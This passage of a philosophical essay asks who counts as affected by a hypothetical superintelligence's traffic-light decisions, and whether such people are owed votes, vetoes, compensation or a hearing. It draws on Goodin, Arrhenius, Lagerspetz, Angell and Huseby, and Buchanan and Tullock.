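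This seems the most convincing account for promises and policies, but it would be dangerous as a test of who is affected. Brown allows that an agency which has taken reasonable steps to warn people isn't responsible if they go on expecting no change. He cites a European case that Italian investors in Greek government bonds lost, partly because the European Central Bank had made clear that it couldn't control the outcome. A superintelligence could warn everyone, in a single notice, that any of its acts might change anyone's life in any way. If a warning were enough to remove people from the affected set, Ben would no longer count as affected, even though he would still die under A.

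### Whom these tests leave out

People with few plans get little protection. A month-old baby has none, and neither does someone with advanced dementia, though both are alive when the superintelligence chooses and both can lose a great deal. A woman who doesn't know where she will sleep next week may have stopped planning beyond Friday. Goodin also admits that some people prefer a less coherent life and find coherence confining, but he adds that this doesn't entitle anyone else to disrupt their lives.

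A probability threshold disadvantages people whose plans are unlikely to succeed, because a chance can't fall by more than its starting value. If Nora had only a 0.5 percent chance of winning the baking prize, a ripple effect that took it away entirely would still fall below a threshold of 1 percentage point. A poor student with a similarly small chance of getting to university could lose all of it without counting as affected, while a rich student whose chance fell from 90 to 88 percent would count.

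Low hopes have a similar effect on the expectation test. Bentham recognised that people who have never known wealth may not feel the lack of it, but he classed that lack as a separate evil because they still miss out on the happiness wealth would bring. Ana, whose life scores 3 under B, may have stopped expecting anything better long ago. If so, a decision that keeps her at 3 disappoints her less than a slightly smaller bonus would disappoint a banker.

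Goodin faces the same problem with unemployment and sickness benefits that rise with a person's past earnings. He defends them partly because people make commitments based on their income, and a high earner's commitments cost more to keep. But he accepts that paying higher earners more conflicts with equality, and claims only that stability is one value among several.

Unjust privileges can also create firm expectations. Suppose that timetable B has given the streets around a former mayor's house a run of green lights for thirty years, and people have paid extra to live there because they can reach the centre in ten minutes. Timetable A would share the green lights evenly. Both tests would favour the residents, who planned around their advantage and would feel its loss, over people in the rest of the city, who have always expected red lights.

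Brown's account doesn't require expectations to be just, though one could add that condition. Without it, a promise from the mayor might be enough to make the residents' expectation legitimate. That expectation would then create only a provisional duty, which stronger reasons could outweigh. Compensation doesn't usually depend on justice either. As Goodin points out, anyone who sprays graffiti on Standard Oil's petrol pumps must pay to clean them, however dubiously Rockefeller built the company.

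The dispute is sharper over land, where an article in PhilArchive's *Results for 'legitimate expectations'* argues against giving settlers' expectations priority over those of the people they dispossessed. It warns that such a rule could encourage people to seize land in the hope that their occupation will one day become legitimate. A superintelligence that protected firm expectations would give people a similar reason to entrench themselves before it chose.

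The worst gaps concern the loss of things that nobody had planned. If A keeps the man in Osaka from marrying the stranger on the bus, neither test counts the loss, because he had no plan to marry her and didn't expect to meet her. Ben's most definite plan may have been to get home for dinner, and if he dies instantly, he never feels disappointed.

### Telling people what it foresees

The examples so far have treated people's plans as fixed while the superintelligence decides, but people plan partly on the basis of what they hear. Suppose the superintelligence announces in January that it intends to switch to A in June, which would send 300 more people a day past the bakery. Nora borrows money for a second oven, two of her neighbours start planning a café, and a baker across town gives up his lease. By May, keeping B would upset all of these plans, which it would not have done in December.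 If the system had meant people to rely on its announcement, then on Brown's account it would be responsible for what they now expected.

These new plans, such as Nora's second oven, can be a reason to keep to the announcement or make up for breaking it, but they can't show that A was the right choice in January. Goodin identifies the same problem with justifying state benefits. Many people plan as if their earnings will stay steady, but the evidence is against them. A study that followed 5,000 American families from 1968 to 1978 found that fewer than half the people in them stayed in the same economic position, while a third rose dramatically and a fifth fell. Their planning is reasonable partly because they know the state will help if their earnings stop. So, Goodin argues, it would be circular to justify the benefits by pointing to expectations that the benefits themselves created.

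Announcing a prediction can also decide whether a plan succeeds. Suppose Nora's bank will lend to her only if the superintelligence predicts that her bakery will last. If it predicts success, she gets the loan and the bakery probably lasts. If it predicts failure, the bank refuses and the bakery fails. Either prediction would be accurate. The superintelligence can't look up p(A) and report it, because p(A) depends on what it reports.

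A superintelligence has just as much control over people's plans when it keeps quiet. If it never tells Nora that her street would suit a bakery, she may never plan one, and a later decision that empties the street wouldn't upset any plan of hers. Bentham thought that laws should ideally come before people form expectations, and he called this the most difficult condition for a legislator to meet. A superintelligence might meet it easily, because it could predict what people were about to start counting on and act a week earlier.

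Brown's account limits this a little. Unlike ordinary people and businesses, an agency that knows it is about to end a long-standing practice has a duty to take reasonable steps to warn the people who rely on that practice. If the agency says nothing, it is responsible for their mistake. A superintelligence that runs a city's buses would therefore have to announce that it was moving a bus stop. But the duty concerns the agency's own conduct, so it wouldn't clearly require the system to announce everything it could foresee about Nora's customers.

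Designers could try to stop the system from controlling the test by counting only the plans people had before it published anything about the choice. That might work for its first few decisions. But after ten years in charge of a city, it would have influenced nearly every plan there, leaving no earlier set to use. Ben's interest in staying alive is much harder to manipulate. A warning could help him avoid the van, but no announcement would make being killed any less of a loss to him.

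### As well off, but differently off

Nora still seems to be affected, even though she scores 7 under both timetables. Comparing her lives by a single score misses this because the gain of a teaching career cancels the loss of the bakery. If the superintelligence looks separately at Nora's health, her livelihood and the project she has built her life around, it will find large differences in at least two of them.

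So her plan can count as one of her interests, and an important one, without a separate plan test. This also avoids the worst gaps, because the superintelligence can include the baby for her health and the man in Osaka for the marriage he would have had, even though neither has a plan at stake. It still has to decide how much detail belongs in a plan, but the answer matters less when the plan is only one of several things it checks.

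Expectations help explain a different kind of claim. Suppose the council moves the bus stop that it promised to keep, but Nora's trade is so good that her life goes no worse and her plan is safe. The council still owes her an explanation, because it led her to rely on its word. Ben, by contrast, has a claim to be counted when someone chooses between A and B even if nobody has ever told him anything about the traffic lights.

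## Who should have a vote or a veto when everyone is foreseeably affected?

The superintelligence could count Ben by weighing his life along with everyone else's and then deciding by itself. It could also hear him out first, give him a vote, or let him block timetable A. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius treats votes, vetoes and the chance to argue one's case as different kinds of influence, and thinks the right kind depends on what a person has at stake.

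The all-affected principle is only that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code that "what touches all similarly must be approved by all." The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the modern version in 1970 and thought it probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw that it might extend the vote across national borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

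### A vote for virtually everyone

Suppose a council can afford either a footbridge near Ana's house or a library near Clara's shop. The footbridge would change Ana's life but not Clara's, and the library would do the reverse. If the council gave votes only to people whose lives its decision actually changed, it couldn't list the voters until it had decided.

Goodin built an argument on this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). As Lagerspetz (2015) reconstructs it in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, it runs roughly like this:

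1. Everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it.
2. Whom the decision affects depends on which option wins, so nobody can identify these people before the vote.
3. The vote must therefore go to everyone who would be affected if any of the options won.
4. The options aren't fixed either. The council could spend the same money on a school in Peru, or on anything else.
5. For almost anyone alive, some possible use of the money would affect her. So almost everyone should have a vote.

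Goodin accepts this conclusion, though many people would take it as proof that the principle is absurd. He writes that, in principle, we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ..." He admits that this is impractical and suggests looking for the closest workable arrangements.

### More options or more foresight

Goodin's argument for giving everyone a vote does not involve chaos or superintelligence. His electorate grows because the council could do so many different things. Ripple effects enlarge the affected set even when there are only two options, because a better forecast shows how they differ for more people.

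The distinction matters because Arrhenius has a good reply to Goodin, but it doesn't address the ripples. He says that a decision affects someone if the options actually under consideration differ in value for her. In his example, one policy gives group X 10 units and group Y −10, while the other gives X 5 and Y 0. Even if Y already has 0, it has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, so the list of voters doesn't depend on the result. This test gives both Ana and Clara a say in the choice between the footbridge and the library. It excludes the farmer in Peru because building her a school isn't one of the options.

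This seems to answer Goodin, as long as someone can say which options are under consideration. The abstract of *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012), which also defends votes for those actually affected, treats identifying those options as a separate problem. If only the options on the agenda count, whoever sets the agenda also chooses the voters. A superintelligence could leave Ana without a vote by never proposing a timetable that would help her.

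But suppose A and B really are the only options. If the superintelligence could foresee how each option would change the lives of eight billion people, most of them would have something at stake in the sense Arrhenius requires. He also suggests scaling each person's influence by the probability that her interests are at stake, and expects that this would leave most people with almost no influence over most decisions. That is true while nobody can trace the effects, but as foresight improves, many of those probabilities rise towards one.

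### How the barely affected outvote the deeply affected

People became interested in the all-affected principle because they hoped it could be used to draw boundaries between groups of voters. Lagerspetz objects that it can't on Goodin's reading, which implies that ideally there would be no boundaries at all. Any workable arrangement needs some, and the principle gives no further guidance on where to put them. If humanity can't vote on a traffic light, a national vote isn't necessarily the next best option. The reasons against asking everyone on Earth, such as the cost and the voters' ignorance of local roads, may also apply to people 300 miles away.

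He also thinks it can be as bad to include too many people as too few. Suppose a decision seriously affects 1,000 people, and another million who have nothing significant at stake also get a vote. The million could then outvote the 1,000 whose lives depend on the result.

Goodin answers that voters with nothing at stake would vote at random. Of a million such voters, about 500,000 would choose each side, their votes would cancel out, and the 1,000 affected people would decide. However, random votes don't cancel exactly. The typical gap between the two sides would be √1,000,000 = 1,000 votes, as large as the entire affected group. Even if all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, they would lose about 16 percent of the time. If the random voters were the whole population of the Earth, the typical gap would be about 89,000 votes, and the 1,000 would lose almost half the time.

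Real voters aren't random either. Lagerspetz points out that they often vote from trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, or dislike of how other people live. Ripple effects would give almost everyone some small interest to vote on. If everyone had an equal vote on the faster timetable that saves every resident five minutes a day and kills Clara, she could lose by 999,999 to one.

An obvious remedy is to give equal votes to everyone whose stake meets a threshold and none to anyone else. Five minutes a day comes to about 30 hours over a year, so a threshold of four weeks would exclude everybody but Clara and give her a veto. That may be right in her case. But the same threshold would give her sole control if she stood to lose five weeks and a million others stood to gain three weeks each, so a threshold can be as unfair to the majority as equal votes are to her.

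Others would replace the principle with the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to the people whom a law binds. This sets aside ripple effects, since the superintelligence's red lights bind drivers in the city but not the roofer in Ireland, even if they change his weather. But Arrhenius notes that he would be liable to prosecution if he went to South Africa and broke its laws, so in one natural sense those laws already bind everyone on Earth, and everyone would get a vote on them. The principle also leaves out people who plainly have something at stake. The Swedish parliament controlled the siting of the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which stood on Sweden's south coast with all of Copenhagen within 40 km. A serious accident would have fallen largely on Danes, who were not bound by Swedish law at home.

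### Votes in proportion to stakes

If both equal votes and thresholds ignore how much people stand to lose, perhaps people with more at stake should have more votes. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (2020), Angell and Huseby defend a simple version, in which each person's share of the votes on a decision equals her share of the total stakes.

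Angell and Huseby show the appeal of weighting votes by stakes with three voters and three decisions. With invented numbers, suppose Ana, Ben and Clara each ask the council for one change to the roads. Each change makes the person who asks for it better off by 10 and each of the others worse off by 2. With equal votes, all three changes fail by two votes to one. With votes in proportion to stakes, each passes by 10 to 4, and everyone ends up 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 better off. Angell and Huseby think people should have a say in a decision because it affects their ability to run their own lives, so those whose lives it affects most should have the most say. That argument doesn't depend on the 6 that each person gains.

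Weighting votes by stake still leaves Clara far short of a majority. Suppose she has 40 years left to live, or about 21 million minutes, and each person's stake is the time they stand to gain or lose. Each of the other residents stands to gain 1,825 minutes over the year, so Clara's vote weighs about 11,500 times as much as anyone else's. But the others have about 1.8 billion minutes at stake between them, so she has only 1.1 percent of the votes. She would win only if each minute of her life counted for at least 87 minutes of other people's travelling time.

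Angell and Huseby could object to the measure, since an hour of a person's life may be worth far more than an hour saved on her journeys. They also say that because people have equal moral worth, it is wrong to sacrifice the vital interests of some to benefit others, except in extreme cases. That rule would protect Clara, but it limits what voters may decide and doesn't follow from weighting their votes.

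The weights give a more sensible result when the choice is between A and B. The 50 people who would die only under A and the 50 who would die only under B have roughly equal stakes, so their votes balance. If A also gets everyone home five minutes sooner, the other residents' tiny votes decide the result in favour of A, just as a small benefit might reasonably break a tie when the same number of people would die either way.

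Giving more votes to people with more at stake requires someone to measure the stakes, and in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin warns that people would exaggerate theirs to get more votes. He prefers to give everyone one vote for representatives who decide on a wide range of matters. Ana may care most about buses and Clara about shops, but if their stakes roughly balance out over all the decisions, equal votes are fair. He accepts that this fails for a body with one narrow job, such as a water board. A system that only set traffic lights would have the same problem.

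Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have also suggested giving each person the same total voting power, to divide among all the decisions that affect her. Ben could save his votes for the evening when the van is coming. But this is an odd way to treat people as equals, because someone who faces mortal danger from ten decisions would have no more votes to defend herself with than someone who faces it from none.

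Another reason for caution is that people have defended giving richer voters more votes by arguing that public decisions affected those with more property more. Lagerspetz describes local elections in Sweden and Finland in which voters had between 1 and 100 votes each, depending on how much tax they paid. Proportional voting also requires everyone to agree beforehand on most of the things that people hold votes to settle. Lagerspetz says it can't begin until they agree on what the issues are, whose interests they affect, by how much, and how to balance those interests fairly.

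A superintelligence might measure people's stakes better than any tax office, but it would be allocating votes on its own proposals, using a forecast that nobody else could check. It would also have to tell people what it foresaw. If it gave Ben a heavy vote without telling him about the van, he might use that vote to get home five minutes sooner.

### Interests without votes

Being affected by a decision may not entitle someone to help make it. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, separates who should make a decision from how they should make it. A university's choice of lecturer matters most to the candidates, but it would be absurd to let them vote on it. The effects on people usually bear on how the decision should be made. Someone deciding whom to marry should be sensitive to the feelings of the people she turns down, though the decision is hers. Some effects shouldn't influence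 even how the decision is made. A hiring committee, for example, should treat the candidates fairly but shouldn't choose the one who most needs the job.

Arrhenius thinks the all-affected principle can accommodate such cases. The woman has a veto over whom she marries, while her suitors may send flowers and poems, which she is free to ignore. But this works only because "influence" is so broad that it covers both a veto and a poem. We need a theory of people's interests and rights to decide who gets which kind of influence, and the answer depends mostly on that theory.

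Some philosophers would drop the principle. Andreas Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argue that none of the usual reasons for it explains why being affected should entitle anyone to take part in a decision. In *Defining the demos*, Saunders would ask what a group may do to outsiders, instead of which outsiders should join its votes. On this approach, a Dane who lived near Barsebäck could say that Sweden had no right to put her in that much danger, even if she had no vote there. A vote might not have helped her anyway, because there were more Swedes than Danes.

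This approach suits ripple effects because a superintelligence could consider eight billion people's interests without asking any of them to vote. The limits on its actions could also protect Clara when voters wouldn't. But the superintelligence would be the only judge of what people's interests are and whether it has respected them. If it mistook Nora's bakery for only a way to earn a living, nobody could correct it.

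Lagerspetz proposes that a significant effect on someone's life usually gives her some right to be heard. Depending on the setting, she might be entitled to information, consultation, or a way to complain or appeal. A system that could talk to everyone at once could hear far more people than a council can. Nora could explain what the bakery means to her, and the superintelligence would have to answer, but neither she nor a million other people could block a timetable by speaking. For most foreseeable effects, a right to be heard seems more fitting than either a vote or no say at all.

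However, a hearing protects Ben only if the system takes what he says into account, and many people would want stronger protection from something as powerful as a sovereign AI. A veto is attractive because it would protect him even if the system had stopped giving weight to his interests.

### Eight billion vetoes

Suppose that each of n people can veto an act, and that each objects with probability p, independently of the others. The act goes ahead only if nobody objects, which has probability

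(1 − p)^n

If each of eight billion people could veto any act, and each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, an average of eight people would object to each act and only about one act in 3,000 would go ahead. For an act to have at least an even chance of going ahead, each person's probability of objecting would have to be no higher than about one in 11.5 billion.

In practice, objections aren't independent. If people objected only in blocs of 1,000, and each bloc had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, more than 99 percent of acts would pass. But ripple effects reach people in different ways and at different times, so objections to them would probably be more scattered than objections to a tax or a war.

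Reducing the number of vetoes seems the natural solution. Each of these rows uses invented probabilities:

| Who has a veto | Number | Chance that each objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Earth | 8 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.03% |
| Everyone in the city | 1 million | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |
| People with a 5% risk of death from the act | 2,000 | 1 in 10 | below 10^−91 |
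| People who would die from the act | 50 | 9 in 10 | 10^−50 |

Narrowing the group from the world to the city makes a veto less likely, because it removes people without making the rest any more likely to object. But a threshold based on stakes removes the people with little reason to object and keeps those with the most, so the two smallest groups in the table are far more certain to block the act than the two largest.

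Anyone with a veto can also use it to bargain. A resident who doesn't mind the new timetable might object anyway and offer to withdraw the objection if the city gives her a parking space.

### Both timetables blocked

A self-regarding veto, which lets a person block a decision only so far as it concerns her, would stop most of these abuses. Ben couldn't use it to object to Ana's dinner, but he could use it against a timetable that kills him.

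Suppose the superintelligence publishes a complete forecast of the year. The 50 people who would die only under A veto A, and the 50 who would die only under B veto B. Each is entitled to her veto, since nothing concerns a person more than whether she lives. Switching the lights off is a third option, but the people who would die at the unlit junctions would veto that too. The superintelligence has to do something, but someone would veto every option.

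One way to end the deadlock is to allow vetoes only against changes, but this protects whoever is already safe. The city would keep timetable B by default, and the 50 people who die under it would have no right to object. Any one of the 40 people who would die only under timetable C could block a switch to it, and ten more people would then die than under C.

Limiting vetoes to what the system does, rather than what it allows, runs into the same difficulty, because running the lights under B is also something the system does. If Ben's death under A gives him a veto, it is hard to see why a woman who dies under B shouldn't have one. Tossing a coin would be fair between them, but the loser would still have a veto unless they had given it up beforehand.

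The deadlock comes from combining three demands: that everyone who would lose her life has a veto, that inaction counts as an option like any other, and that the superintelligence must choose. All three can be met only if at least one option would kill nobody who could have lived under another. Cederborg's proposal avoids the deadlock by instead giving people control over the preferences about them that the AI adopts, so it doesn't save Ben from an AI that merely has other priorities.

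### Paying people to withdraw

When the losses are ordinary, compensation can often end a deadlock. Suppose A is worth $20 to each of a million residents and costs 1,000 shopkeepers $5,000 each. The residents gain $20 million and the shopkeepers lose $5 million, so the city could fully compensate every shopkeeper and have $15 million left to share.

With real vetoes, though, each shopkeeper could hold out for more. If even two of them demanded the whole $15 million, the city couldn't satisfy both. It could avoid this by letting an independent court set the payments, but then the shopkeepers would have a right to compensation and no longer a right to refuse. Compensation is probably good enough for lost trade, but it is less satisfactory for Nora, because it could leave her as well off as before in a life she didn't choose.

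Compensation doesn't work for Ben. The city could pay his family, and he might care about that a great deal, but no payment would leave him as well off as he would have been alive. Some people might accept death in return for their children's security, but a system of vetoes can't depend on finding 50 of them, and it would be ugly if most of them were poor.

People accept money for small risks of death, as when they take a dangerous job. Suppose a timetable would add 50 deaths a year in a city of a million, and each resident would accept $100 for the extra 1 in 20,000 risk. The city could buy everyone's agreement for $100 million. If a perfect forecast identified the 50 who would die, the other 999,950 would need no compensation, but those 50 would presumably refuse any sum. The city could then no longer buy everyone's agreement, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

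### Steering around the losses

The superintelligence could instead try to remove the reason for the veto. Ben objects to A because of the van. If the system can hold the van at a red light, he no longer has a serious objection, and neither does anyone else it can save this way.

The superintelligence couldn't publish the year's 100 names in January, because chaos would probably keep it from foreseeing particular crashes more than an hour ahead. By the time it could identify someone with a veto, it could often just prevent the crash. A deadlock over a whole year's deaths would require far more foresight than seems possible.

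Steering won't always work, however. Saving Ben might mean stopping the van in front of a motorcyclist. There are also situations like the one at half past five, where the system can see the crash coming but can't change the lights again before it happens. And a veto needs only one person to remain in danger. If the system could prevent each of 50 deaths with a probability of 90 percent, independently, it would save 45 people on average. The chance of saving all 50 would be

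0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 200. For an even chance, it would have to succeed 98.6 percent of the time with each person.

So steering works very well for reducing deaths but doesn't reliably satisfy vetoes. A unanimity rule would treat a timetable that kills five people the same as one that kills 50. The rescues also have further effects, but most of the people they reach have no veto under a test based on foreseeable effects, because the system can't tell whether they gain or lose.

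### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

The remaining option is to ask people to agree to general rules instead of single acts. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the classic argument for this. It starts from two drawbacks of making decisions together. The first is the harm a person expects when others decide against her, which shrinks as more people have to agree and disappears when everyone does. The second is the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which rises steeply as a group approaches unanimity. A sensible person would therefore accept voting rules that require less than unanimity for many everyday decisions.

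But Buchanan and Tullock wanted everyone to consent to the rules themselves, and they thought this much easier to get than consent to each decision. Someone voting on a single road scheme knows whether it passes her house, but someone choosing a rule for all future road schemes doesn't know which will help her and which will hurt her. That uncertainty gives even a selfish person a reason to choose a rule that works well for people in general.

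Suppose the city votes in January on a rule that the superintelligence must run whichever timetable it expects to kill the fewest people. Under this rule, the superintelligence would choose timetable C over timetable B. Each resident's yearly risk of being killed would fall from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 25,000, and her risk over thirty years would fall from about 0.15 percent to 0.12 percent. Since everyone would be a little safer, nobody would yet have a reason to object on her own account.

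If the superintelligence published a complete forecast before the vote, the 40 people who would die only under C would vote against the rule, because they would know what it would do to them and it would no longer be a general rule for them. Insurance has the same weakness. Homeowners will share the cost of fires while nobody knows whose house will burn, but once everyone knows, those whose houses won't burn have no selfish reason to pay.

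The system also couldn't avoid this problem by keeping the forecast secret until after the vote, because it can't treat Clara's vote as consent if it knows that the rule will kill her. It would be more honest to hold the vote before anyone made a forecast, or to choose rules that apply for so long that nobody could forecast whom they would hurt. The second option is easy for road deaths. Even a superintelligence couldn't foresee particular crashes anywhere near ten years ahead, so if a rule lasted that long, the system would share the voters' uncertainty about whom it would hurt.

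It wouldn't share their uncertainty about everything. Ben already knows that he rides a bicycle. If a rule made car journeys faster by making cycling more dangerous, he could object without a forecast. Buchanan and Tullock thought their argument had little relevance to a society sharply divided into lasting classes or ethnic or religious groups, whose members could predict which side they would be on. A superintelligence might find many more such divisions. If it could tell from medical records who would be frail in twenty years, those people would know how a rule about slow pedestrian crossings would affect them.

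Unanimity is as unlikely for a rule as for an act. If one person in a billion objects out of principle, spite or a misunderstanding, a rule that needs the consent of eight billion people has the same 0.0003 chance of passing. A large majority is the most anyone could realistically expect. Those who vote against the rule haven't consented to it, and neither have babies, so the rule would still need limits to protect them. But Goodin's argument for equal votes is most convincing for a general rule, because it covers many decisions, which gives people's stakes the best chance of balancing out.

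A resident voting in January would also have a reason to add a second clause to the rule, requiring the superintelligence to rescue anyone it later foresees being in danger if it can do so without putting others in equal danger. The clause makes everyone safer, since anyone might need rescuing. If the system sees the van coming in June and can safely stop it, Ben's vote in January doesn't excuse letting him die. If stopping the van would kill someone else, the system can truthfully tell Ben that it is following a rule he had reason to accept, but he still has strong reason to wish it would break the rule.
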